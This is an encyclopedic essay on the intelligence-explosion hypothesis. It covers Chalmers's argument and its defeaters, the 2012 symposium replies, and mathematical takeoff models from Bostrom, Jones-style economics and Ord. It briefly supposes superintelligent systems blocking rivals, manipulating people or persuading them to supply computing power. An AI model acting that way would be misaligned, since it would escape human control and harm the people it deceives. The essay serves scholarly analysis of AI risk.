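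### Correlation obstacles

Even if each generation of machines programs better than the last, the machines might not get any better at solving scientific or social problems, fighting wars or making peace. Chalmers regards the extent of the connection between these abilities as an open question. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to an underlying general intelligence. But this pattern need not hold for machines built very differently from humans. Even a good measure of intelligence might correlate strongly with skill at calculation and only weakly with wisdom.

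Chalmers replies with the indirect connection described earlier, in which great designers can build systems that have qualities they lack. A programming system that is hopeless at diplomacy might write a program that is good at it. He therefore expects the self-amplifying capacity to correlate more closely with the capacity to *create* skilled systems than with the skills themselves, and suspects that enough capacities will rise together to make any explosion interesting.

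This is plausible for skills that a programmer can test quickly. A machine can check in moments whether a program sorts a list correctly. Finding out whether a program is good at keeping the peace would take years and the cooperation of several governments, so the ability to program may help much less there. Chalmers does not claim otherwise, and the general argument does not require him to, since an explosion in one important capacity would be enough to change the world.

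### Manifestation obstacles

Chalmers divides the defeaters into situational ones, where circumstances prevent intelligent systems from using their capacity, and motivational ones, where the systems do not want to use it or someone deliberately stops them. Either kind could arise on the way to human-level AI, between human-level AI and AI+, or between AI+ and superintelligence.

Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages. Chalmers cannot rule out a world war, or an accident with self-replicating nanotechnology, that ends technological progress before AI arrives. The artificial systems might also cause a disaster. He notes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run short of some resource, usually energy. But he thinks foreseeable energy supplies would be enough for many generations of AI+, which would probably also find new ways to exploit energy. He says much the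 same about money and other social resources.

He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind. As an intelligence explosion approaches, most people may not want to create AI or AI+. Governments might try to prevent it by legal, financial or military means, though he doubts that they could do so indefinitely. In a footnote he reports asking cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether the United States might try to stop AI because of the risk of an explosion. The consensus was that it would not, because holding back would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. On this reasoning, fear of AI could lead to an arms race and speed up AI development.

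The machines too might be unwilling to create successors, either because their designers made them so or because they are intelligent enough to see that it is not in their interests, as Good had suggested of his selfish machine. AI+ systems might also be able to stop others from going further.

A believer in the singularity might naturally respond that if even one AI+ strongly values creating more intelligent systems, it will do so whatever the others prefer. The arithmetic seems to support this response. If there were twenty AI+ systems, each with an independent 95% chance of being unwilling, the chance that all twenty were unwilling would be only about 36%.

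Chalmers accepts the response only when the willing system is the first AI+ to exist. If it comes later, earlier systems may already control what it can do and block it. A willing system needs hardware, energy and time, all of which others can withhold. The outcome therefore depends on how many systems are willing, the order in which they appear, and how much power each has over the rest. Chalmers finds these things hard to predict and does not try to settle them. He concludes overall that a number of interesting capacities will probably explode if there are no defeaters, and that it is far from obvious that there will be any.

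### The symposium of 2012

Chalmers wanted opponents to name the obstacle they had in mind, and they could do so in the commentaries in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The idea for the symposium came up at a party at the end of a 2010 conference on consciousness in Tucson, according to Awret, who later edited it. Nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers contributed to the 26 commentaries, as did a psychiatrist and a mathematician, among others.

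In his reply, Chalmers sorts the commentaries by their attitude to the singularity:

| Attitude | Number | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Think it likely | 4 | Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Tipler |
| Lean that way, or discuss it sympathetically | about 11 | Blackmore, Broderick, Corabi and Schneider, Dainton, Goertzel, McCorduck, Shanahan, Steinhart, Shulman and Bostrom, Voorhees, Yampolskiy |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | Dennett, Hanson, Prinz |
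| Wholeheartedly sceptical | about 7 | Aleksander, Bringsjord, Greenfield, Heylighen, McDermott, Nunn, Plotnitsky |

These add up to 25. The philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness, does not appear in the count.

Sympathetic commentaries outnumber sceptical ones by fifteen to ten on these figures, but this is weak evidence of the argument's strength. The editor had invited many of the contributors, and they were not a representative sample of any profession. Most of the sympathetic commentaries were mainly about other subjects, such as personal identity or the character of a world after the singularity. Chalmers counted about twelve commentaries that were mainly about whether AI or a singularity will happen. These include all seven of the wholeheartedly sceptical commentaries but only four of the fifteen sympathetic ones. The eight AI researchers also disagreed with one another.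 Three thought a singularity likely, three were sympathetic, and Aleksander and McDermott rejected it outright.

Two of the four firm believers had their own arguments. The physicist Frank Tipler claimed that the laws of nature require a singularity. On his account, the universe must eventually collapse, because endless expansion would let black holes evaporate, which he takes to violate quantum mechanics. The collapse can obey the laws of thermodynamics only if something steers it, and no carbon-based creature would survive long enough to do so, so there must be artificial intelligence. Chalmers left the physics to physicists, most of whom he expected to dispute it, but pointed out that nothing in the argument shows that the machines steering the collapse must be more intelligent than people.

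Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, thought the abstract debate was out of date because his "Gödel machines", designs for programs that rewrite their own code, were already well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that we should be cautious when researchers make bold claims for their own frameworks, particularly when the working versions lag so far behind the theory.

Chalmers found that, among the wholehearted sceptics, only Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky engaged with his premises in detail. Plotnitsky suggested that the brain and its evolution may be too complex to reproduce, but Chalmers thought this unlikely if researchers had centuries to try. Bringsjord's argument, like the objections of Greenfield, Heylighen, Nunn and Dennett, depends on what intelligence is and belongs with the debate about the nature of mind. McDermott, Hanson and Prinz asked whether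 an intelligence explosion will happen and whether it would matter if it did.

### McDermott on limits

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, made two objections in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012). One was that the argument is unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that McDermott had overlooked the fixed minimum step δ, which rules out such a series by definition.

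This is logically right, but it only moves the disagreement to another premise, that each system will in fact create a successor that is better by δ. Shrinking steps are what we would expect to see if that premise were false. McDermott presented diminishing returns as a flaw in the reasoning, when they are a reason to doubt a premise. Chalmers acknowledged that one could question the premise, and complained that McDermott had ignored the original article's discussion of it.

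The other objection was that no method of producing intelligence can be extended without limit. McDermott tried to prove this using P ≠ NP, a conjecture from computer science. It says, roughly, that for some problems a program can check a proposed answer quickly, but no program can find an answer quickly in every case. Under McDermott's definition of an extendible method, the programs it produced would have to solve ever larger problems of this kind in reasonable time. If the conjecture is true, as most computer scientists believe, no such method exists. However, this definition requires much more than an intelligence explosion does. Humans can't solve these problems quickly either, and a machine could be vastly better than humans at science, engineering and politics without being able to.

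Chalmers himself gave a simpler answer. He needs an extendible method only for the short step from AI to AI+, and he expects more intelligent systems to keep inventing better methods after that. This does not fully address a more practical point of McDermott's, which Awret's summary includes. Hardware breakthroughs come in unpredictable jumps, so one cannot count on a smooth path from each machine to the next. If the next jump took a century, the explosion would stall for that long, even though a better machine was possible all along.

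McDermott accepted that something could be more intelligent than humans. He agreed that it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the highest level possible. He was willing to allow hundreds of AI+ systems, but he doubted the large step from there to AI++.

### Hanson on whether the conclusion matters

Robin Hanson made nearly the opposite complaint. Awret reports that he accepted all three premises. In his commentary, *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), Hanson agrees that civilisation should have vastly greater mental capacities within centuries. But he thinks this follows from extending historical trends, so Chalmers's analysis adds little. Average intelligence test scores have been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture and the economy have been growing too. Given time, these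 trends would lead to superintelligence without any machines that design machines.

Chalmers replied that Hanson had left out the timing. A gain of three IQ points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years. That would give the average person a score of about 190 by present standards, which might count as AI+, but the gain is far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse. Economic and cultural growth is a more powerful force, but by Hanson's account it took about 100,000 years to produce an increase of that size. Another such increase in 300 years would require growth more than 300 times as fast, and Chalmers found no argument for so large an acceleration.

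Hanson and Chalmers disagree partly about what to measure. Hanson was more interested in the capacities of a whole civilisation than in those of any single machine. An economy that grows by 3% a year is about 7,000 times as large after three centuries, so a huge increase in the total may seem normal to an economist. But a society that does 7,000 times as much thinking need not contain anyone who thinks better than people do now, and Chalmers's conclusion is about individual systems far more intelligent than any human. The danger of superintelligence and the time people would have to adjust depend greatly on whether it arrives in that form, in a few machines and perhaps within decades. Historical trends give little guidance on that question, so Hanson's objection does not make Chalmers's argument redundant.

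### Prinz on simulation and self-destruction

In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz claimed that the argument proves too much, because if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already. He relied on Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that advanced civilisations would run so many simulations of minds like ours that most such minds would be simulated. Superintelligent beings would then probably be simulating us, and Prinz thought they would likely destroy us before we created an AI++ that could threaten them.

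Chalmers had some sympathy for the simulation argument but doubted its last step, that our makers would destroy us in self-defence. Scientists already run many simulations without watching them and look only at the statistics afterwards. Superintelligent beings might simulate millions of universes in the same way. An unwatched simulation would pose little threat to its makers, especially if they took precautions against anything leaking out, and they would have no reason to interrupt it. Even so, the simulation might not run long enough for us to build an AI++, since our makers might have set it to stop earlier for reasons unrelated to us.

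Prinz's other argument, which does not depend on simulations, is that we may destroy ourselves with weapons, disease or environmental damage before any singularity. He had made a similar point at a seminar with Chalmers, where he called human extinction more likely than a singularity. The Brains Blog's *The Singularity, Again* lists some of his scenarios, including a global pandemic, a scientific experiment that goes wrong, an alien attack and a depressed teenager with a miniature nuclear weapon.

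Chalmers did not dispute that such disasters were possible. Each would be a situational defeater, and he was content to conclude that there will be a singularity if there are no defeaters, so Prinz had not strictly contradicted him. But estimating how likely superintelligence is also requires estimating how likely the disasters are, and neither philosopher offered more than an impression. The severity of a disaster matters too. A pandemic that set research back by fifty years would delay AI without preventing it, and Chalmers's time limit of centuries leaves room for several such delays.

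### The superteacher

One of the objections Chalmers found most interesting came from outside the symposium. During a discussion at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience remarked that what holds for designing machines may also hold for teaching people. Chalmers turned this into a parody of Good's paragraph. In it, a superteacher is someone whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still. The result would be a "teaching explosion" that left present education far behind.

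Nobody expects this to happen. People have been training teachers for thousands of years, and education has improved but not exploded. If Good's argument has the same form, its form alone cannot make it convincing.

Chalmers suggests two places where the parody may fail. First, we may not be able to train a superteacher, since ordinary teacher training may produce only ordinary teachers however much we improve it. Second, a teacher who is 10% better than another may not have pupils who are 10% better at teaching. If pupils inherit half of their teacher's advantage over the average, a teacher 10% above average would train teachers who are 5% above average, and they would train teachers who are 2.5% above, so the advantage would fade over the generations.

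A teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has, and every pupil starts from the beginning. A program's designer can change its structure, give it more memory and start from an exact copy of the previous version, so each generation can keep all the advantages of the last. These differences remove two causes of diminishing returns. Other causes may remain, above all that each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

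The parody therefore succeeds against Good's paragraph, where he moves from "could design even better machines" to an explosion without considering how large each improvement would be. It does not refute Chalmers, because he states the missing assumption in the proportionality thesis. A defender can accept the thesis for machines and reject it for teachers, but needs some evidence about machines to justify the difference.

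Chalmers expressed "mild disappointment" that the commentaries lacked this discussion. The complaint is slightly unfair to the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who, by Awret's account, suggested that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the capacity to design. Chalmers did not address this suggestion in his reply to Aleksander. He answered two other points, that human-level AI is still far off and that we would need to understand our own minds completely before we could build something more intelligent than ourselves. He replied that the first is no objection to AI within centuries, and that engineers could copy a brain, or let a program learn or evolve, without understanding how the result works.

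## Models of how fast machine intelligence could grow

Equations can make the dispute about diminishing returns more exact, because they show how quickly returns would have to shrink or grow to produce each outcome. The best-known equation comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. If developers put in a hundred units of effort a year and each unit of intelligence takes twenty, the system gains five units a year. The equation is close to a definition, so it cannot be used to predict growth without assumptions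 about how the two quantities change as the system improves. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, complains that Bostrom supplies no units for these quantities, but still finds the model useful for spelling out intuitions.

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Thorstad reads him as arguing that a fast or moderate takeoff is highly likely, a stronger claim than his central case for danger requires.

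### Three kinds of growth

Suppose that optimization power grows in proportion to some power of intelligence, *I*, and that recalcitrance does too. Dividing one by the other gives

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*ᵐ

where *c* sets the pace and *m* sets the shape of the curve. If design effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, *m* is 1. If recalcitrance also falls as 1/*I*, *m* is 2. If it rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel and *m* is 0.

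Every case in the table starts at *I* = 1 and uses a *c* of 0.693 a year, so that intelligence doubles every year when *m* is 1.

| *m* | Intelligence after ten years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | about 20 |
| 0.9 | about 194 |
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 1.1 | about 135,000 (infinite after 14.4 years) |
| 2 | infinite after 1.44 years |

Growth is exponential when *m* = 1. When *m* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, but intelligence still increases without limit. With *m* = 0.5, for example, it rises roughly as the square of time. When *m* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and, as in Solomonoff's equations, intelligence becomes infinite after a finite time, here 1/((*m* − 1)*c*) years.

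A takeoff can be slow even when the exponent is above 1. With *m* = 1.01 and the same *c*, the model takes 144 years to reach infinity. Much of the later literature is about whether growth is hyperbolic, but estimating how much warning people would have also requires knowing how fast that growth would be.

### Bostrom's eighteen months

Bostrom works through his own hyperbolic case. According to Thorstad, intelligence in this case doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures do not fit the plain curve with *m* = 2, which would double at 9 months if it reached infinity at 18.

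The difference is that people keep working too. Suppose that we start the clock when the AI contributes exactly as much to its own improvement as its human developers do. They go on supplying a constant effort, *c*, while the AI supplies *cI*. With recalcitrance at 1/*I*, the equation becomes

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *cI*) / (1/*I*) = *cI* + *cI*²

Bostrom assumes that human effort alone doubled the system's capacity every 18 months, which makes *c* equal to (ln 2)/18 per month. The solution, with *t* in months, is

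*I*/(1 + *I*) = ½ × 2^(*t*/18)

The left side starts at one half and approaches 1 as *I* goes to infinity. Since the right side reaches 1 at 18 months, *I* goes to infinity as that time approaches. Intelligence has doubled by 7.5 months, when the left side is ⅔, and it passes a thousand just before 18 months.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that recalcitrance falls. The next table changes only the recalcitrance, with the same starting point and the same effort from people and machine.

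| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after 18 months | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | infinite | n/a |
| Stays constant | 3 | about 200 |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | 2.1 | 7 |

Yudkowsky had made this the central issue a year before the book, in his report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013). He framed it as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Each of the three rows represents a different guess about those returns.

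Benthall draws attention to the bottom row, where optimization power and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence. Growth then settles to a constant amount per year, and there is no explosion. He thinks this could easily happen, since a system would presumably make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for each new one. He also says that Bostrom never mentions that recalcitrance could rise, which is not quite fair, because Bostrom concedes that improvements to brain emulations may soon meet diminishing returns.

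### Why Bostrom expects low recalcitrance

Bostrom has five suggestions about how recalcitrance might be low at the critical time:

- The first brain emulation may be very hard to build, but once it works, engineers could simplify its neurons, run it faster and scan more people.
- A system with a small stock of knowledge could improve greatly by absorbing a large one, such as the Library of Congress.
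- Developers could run the same system on more or faster hardware.
- A single missing insight about software might separate a mediocre system from a superintelligent one.
- A system might improve slowly while its general reasoning was weak, and then quickly once that reasoning was good enough to work on the system itself.

Thorstad accepts that the first three are plausible, but sees no reason to think that any of them would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which has helped us only to a limited extent. He thinks the last two merely restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

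Thorstad is right that none of the five suggestions shows a long run of easy improvements. He agrees that improvements such as training on larger datasets matter, and these have made AI systems much more capable. But a system can absorb a given dataset only once. The suggestion about a missing insight is different, because one insight could produce a large improvement by itself. Bostrom gives no evidence that such an insight exists, though it is hard to see what evidence anyone could have in advance. One can reasonably give it a small probability and still think it worth some precaution.

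### Benthall on data and hardware

Benthall tries to measure recalcitrance for one task, prediction. He chooses prediction because it is useful for almost any goal and statisticians understand it well. Hacking and social manipulation, two of the "superpowers" that Bostrom attributes to a superintelligence, depend partly on predicting how networks and people will behave. Benthall reasons that if prediction is hard to improve, intelligence is too.

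He models the predictor as a Bayesian agent. It starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, observes some data and updates by Bayes' theorem:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the prior probability of hypothesis H, and P(H|D) is its probability given the data D. An agent of this type can improve in four ways. It can calculate the update more accurately, until the calculation is exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could have a better prior, but the prior is by definition whatever the agent did not learn from data, so it has no intelligent way to choose one. It can also get better data, with no obvious limit, but this requires interacting with the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system can't undergo an intelligence explosion by rewriting its own code. It would need hardware and data, and if these become harder to obtain as it improves,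 its recalcitrance rises.

The argument shows that limits exist but not how far away they are. Recalcitrance is infinite for an agent that already calculates perfectly, but no real system is close to that. Exact Bayesian updating is far too slow for most realistic problems, so every practical system approximates, and a better approximation may help a great deal. The claim about the prior also depends on treating the agent in isolation. A system that designs a successor can test many designs on problems it has already met and keep the one that learns fastest. The successor then starts with a better prior, which its designer obtained from data in the ordinary way.

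Benthall's conclusion also applies only to a system that improves without outside help, but Bostrom's scenarios don't require an AI to improve alone. It could buy computing time, persuade people to supply it, or work for a company that willingly provides it. In areas with exact rules, such as the game of Go or formal proofs, a system can generate its own data. Benthall says that the argument is not decisive. Its useful point is that speed depends on things outside the machine, and he recommends that people who worry about AI turn to policy on data access and storage.

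### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the assumed growth in machine intelligence.

He first argues that a claim that intelligence will grow faster and faster through several orders of magnitude is improbable from the start, so it needs very strong evidence. Even ordinary exponential growth may be too slow, since at 2% a year a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Periods of accelerating growth also tend to end. In 1960, a well-known model of world population projected hyperbolic growth that would reach infinity in 2026. The United Nations later projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

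Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find, just as fish become harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, according to a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and the industry kept improving chips only by adding enormous amounts of labour and capital. Artificial researchers might have better memories, but Thorstad thinks this would not solve the problem, because the remaining ideas would be harder for any researcher to find.

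The next difficulty is bottlenecks. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of a process's time become instant and the rest can't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. AI research depends on many slow steps, such as mining materials, building factories and generating power, and a single step that can't be sped up could hold up the rest.

Physical constraints are a fourth reason. The best circuits already use transistors only about ten atoms wide, and pushing more energy through a chip risks overheating it. New semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars. Engineers may find ways around some of these limits, but growth is likely to slow while they look.

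Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew at the same rate, computers became 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which few people would claim. He cites a survey which found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

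This last piece of evidence depends partly on the choice of scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the Elo ratings used for chess are logarithms of an underlying measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. If a program's Elo rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially.

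Scale does not affect the other four reasons in this way, but they differ in what they can establish. Physical limits show that growth must stop somewhere, as Chalmers accepts, but not that it will stop before superintelligence. Bottlenecks limit the speed of progress, but a tenfold increase would still be dramatic. The argument about research productivity looks like the most serious objection, because it is based on measurements and applies long before any physical limit.

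### What the record of computer chips implies

Bostrom also appeals to semiconductors. His reason for setting recalcitrance at 1/*I* is roughly Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, going from 1 to 2 takes as much effort as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so each additional unit takes less effort as the total rises.

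Thorstad replies that Bostrom misreads the history in two ways. Effort was not constant, because the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, and the doublings were in hardware, which is not the same as intelligence. He concludes that the evidence points to rising recalcitrance, which on Bostrom's own model would not produce even exponential growth.

The objection about effort is weaker than it looks, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit, not one more doubling. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Each doubling took eighteen times as much research at the end of that period as at the start, but each additional transistor took about 1/165,000 as much. If the unit is a transistor, recalcitrance fell over the whole period, roughly as 1/*I*^0.81 instead of 1/*I*.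 With this exponent, intelligence in Bostrom's model becomes infinite after about 23 months instead of 18.

The argument therefore depends on the objection that hardware isn't intelligence. Suppose that intelligence rises by one point with each doubling of hardware. The effort needed to gain a point then rose eighteenfold, so recalcitrance did rise, as Thorstad says. The speed of further progress depends on how much design effort the machines supply. If that effort grows in proportion to their score in points, progress becomes very slow. If it grows in proportion to the hardware, because twice as many chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, the explosion happens on the same date as before, since this is the same process measured in different units.

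The dispute is therefore about how much more research additional computing power would produce once machines can do the research. Transistor counts and chess ratings don't measure this, because people did nearly all of the research behind both. The calculation for chips also leaves out the time and money needed to build the factories, to which Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies.

### A condition for explosive growth

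Economists have a standard model of research that gets harder as it proceeds. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, and several recent models of AI research adapt it. Let *A* be the level of technology and *L* the number of researchers. Then

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1 − β)

The constant δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1. When it is below 1, researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent β, which is above zero, represents "fishing out", in which new ideas become harder to find as more are discovered. It makes the power of *A* less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential when the number of researchers is fixed.

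Now let *A* measure how efficiently AI systems use computing power, and suppose that these systems can do the research as well as people. The number of artificial researchers is then the available computing power, *C*, multiplied by *A*. Replacing *L* with *CA* gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If *C* is fixed, growth is hyperbolic when λ is greater than β. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states the same condition as *r* = λ/β > 1 and calls *r* the returns to research. If research effort grows steadily, *r* is the number of times technology doubles each time the effort doubles.

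In the chip industry, research effort doubled about 4.2 times (an eighteenfold rise) between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times, so *r* was about 5. The industry therefore easily passes the test for explosive growth, even though its research productivity fell eighteenfold. Falling research productivity is compatible with an explosion as long as the research workforce grows with the technology it creates. Thorstad knows that some defenders build diminishing returns into their models, and he takes this as a concession to his side. But diminishing returns can't settle the dispute for either side until someone measures how steep they are.

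However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that *r* is hard to estimate well for frontier AI. It also lists two simplifications in the model. The model assumes that thinking alone drives progress, so it overstates growth, because real AI research also needs experiments, possibly very large ones. But it also holds computing power fixed, which makes the forecast too cautious, since computing power would probably increase in practice.

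The equation also treats doubling efficiency as doubling the research workforce, which is questionable. A thousand copies of one excellent researcher would have the same blind spots, and science often advances through disagreement between people with different training. But a laboratory that hires a thousand people has to accept progressively weaker candidates, while the thousandth copy is as able as the first. Copies could also specialise after being made. Together, these considerations suggest a λ below 1, though how far below is a guess.

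Other models connect AI research to the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* describes two feedback loops that reinforce each other. Progress in one area of research makes researchers in other areas more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Together, the loops might produce explosive growth even if neither could alone. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* applies estimates of research returns from Bloom and others to a similar model. In that model, automating 13% of tasks would be enough for explosive growth if automation spread evenly through every sector.

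That number marks only the point where growth begins to accelerate. Growth just past that point can take a very long time to become dramatic, as the 144-year example shows. The number also concerns the size of the economy rather than the intelligence of any one machine, the distinction that divided Hanson and Chalmers.

### Weak and strong versions

In a 2025 paper, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, answer critics such as Thorstad in two ways. They develop a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur, and argue from data on machine learning that the required assumptions are plausible. They also distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. Roughly, the weak version predicts a period of rapid progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research, but does not require growth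 to keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude. They think the case for the weak version is much stronger, the objections to it are less compelling, and its implications for safety are nearly as worrying.

Thorstad's bottleneck example shows why the distinction matters. If a tenth of the work cannot speed up, the strong version faces a serious problem, but progress could still be ten times as fast. Ord uses the same multiple to argue that faster progress could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve did not change. If AI research ran at ten times its human speed, each calendar year would bring a decade's worth of progress, and lawmakers, safety researchers and the public would have to react in months to what would otherwise have taken years.

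The weak version supports fewer conclusions than the strong one. A tenfold speed-up that lasted six months would yield five years' worth of progress. Whether this produced anything far beyond human intelligence would depend on how capable the systems were at the start. Thorstad adds that a slower rise gives competitors time to keep up, so it is harder to argue that one system would come to dominate. A defender of the weak version therefore has to estimate how large the burst would be. The strong version doesn't require this estimate because it assumes that growth continues.

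### How long each generation takes

Machine intelligence improves in steps, because developers must design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one, but most growth equations treat improvement as continuous. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time", by analogy with the spread of disease and nuclear chain reactions, and argues that it matters more than modellers had realised.

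The curve with *m* = 2 in the first table becomes infinite after 1.44 years. If each loop instead takes a year and the system applies the same formula once per loop, intelligence is 1.7 after one year, 3.7 after two, 13 after three, 131 after four and about 12,000 after five. Intelligence then grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite, because a finite number of loops, each adding a finite amount, can't add up to infinity. This is true of any formula, however steep, as long as each loop takes some minimum time.

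Ord derives an exact rule. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if two conditions hold:

- the times taken by all the successive loops add up to a finite total;
- the improvements from those loops add up to more than any finite amount.

Loop times that halve at each step, as in the speed explosion, meet the first condition because their total is finite. If the loops take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, the total grows without limit and the condition fails. Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. A system whose capability multiplies astronomically in each loop never reaches infinity if its loops shorten as 1/*n*. A system that gains only 1/*n* in the *n*th loop does reach infinity if its loops shorten slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01.

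Nobody expects a real system to reach infinity, and the model is more useful for showing what happens when the loops stop getting shorter. Suppose the first loop takes a year, and each loop takes 10% less time than the one before and makes the system 10% more capable. With no minimum loop time, infinitely many loops would fit into ten years. If no loop can take less than a month, the loops stop getting shorter after the 24th, a little over nine years in, when the system is about ten times as capable as at the start. Its capability then grows exponentially, roughly tripling every year, compared with a 10% gain in the first year.

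Ord thinks progress could plausibly begin at the exponential pace set by human researchers, accelerate while automation shortens the research cycle, and then continue at a much faster but steady exponential pace. It would eventually level off as the systems approached some ceiling. That ceiling might be lower than the highest possible intelligence, because it could come from the best achievable silicon chip, the limits of neural networks, or a lack of training data about things people seldom write down.

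How short the loop could become depends on what the system is improving. Replacing the current method of printing the finest chips might take decades. Designing a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI can rewrite its "scaffold", the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions, in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The fastest loops therefore seem to offer the smallest gains, which is evidence against a takeoff in minutes or hours, but not against one that takes a few years, which Bostrom would still call moderate.

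### What measurements could show

Judging by the table near the start of this section's calculations, it would be hard to settle these questions by fitting a curve to the observed growth of AI capabilities. After one year, intelligence is 1.95 with *m* = 0.9 and 2.05 with *m* = 1.1. No existing measure of machine intelligence is precise enough to tell these values apart with confidence, but after ten years the second curve is almost 700 times as high as the first.

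Ord shows that no stretch of data, however well measured, can settle whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on the entire future relation between capability and progress. Suppose that capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In many economic models, this would be a sign of hyperbolic growth. But if the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential and still never become infinite. Ord regards rising growth rates as some evidence for an explosion and falling rates as some evidence against, but neither as proof.

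One popular measure of AI progress is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It tracks the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long they take people. This horizon has grown exponentially or perhaps faster. But Ord notes that it could become infinite while the system was still less intelligent than a human, because an infinite horizon would mean only that the system never failed at the kinds of task in the test. The system might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality.

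Efficiency, the quantity in the Jones-style equations, has a similar weakness. Recent progress has relied heavily on training systems on problems whose answers a computer can check. Unlimited efficiency might make a system superb at these problems but leave it mediocre at those with no clear way to score the answers, which would be a correlation obstacle in Chalmers's sense.

Generation time is easier to observe than intelligence. A company knows when it began to train a model, when it finished, and when the new model started to help develop the next one. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading developers to report these intervals, particularly for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

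## Objections from the nature of intelligence and mind

The growth models all assume that a machine can be intelligent and that greater intelligence could make it dangerous. Some critics reject these assumptions rather than dispute the rate of growth. They argue that machines have no minds, that intelligence is more than computation, or that the word "intelligence" does not name a single thing that could grow explosively. Others argue that progress in AI so far is no evidence that real intelligence is coming.

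### Searle on minds and motives

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the New York Review of Books in October 2014, under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know". He was already famous for the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The man's answers may satisfy a Chinese speaker outside, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer, which also just manipulates symbols by rules, does not understand anything merely by running a program.

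In the review, Searle distinguishes things that exist regardless of what anyone thinks, such as mountains, from things that exist only because of people's attitudes, such as money. Ned O'Gorman explains in *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014) that Searle puts a machine's computation in the second group. The circuits are real, but their states count as a calculation only because conscious people interpret them that way. Searle therefore thinks that a superintelligent computer would have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and so could not decide to kill us.

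Searle allows that people may one day build an artificial brain that duplicates what real brains do, including consciousness. He compares it to an artificial heart. A computer simulation may help engineers design the heart, but only the finished device pumps blood.

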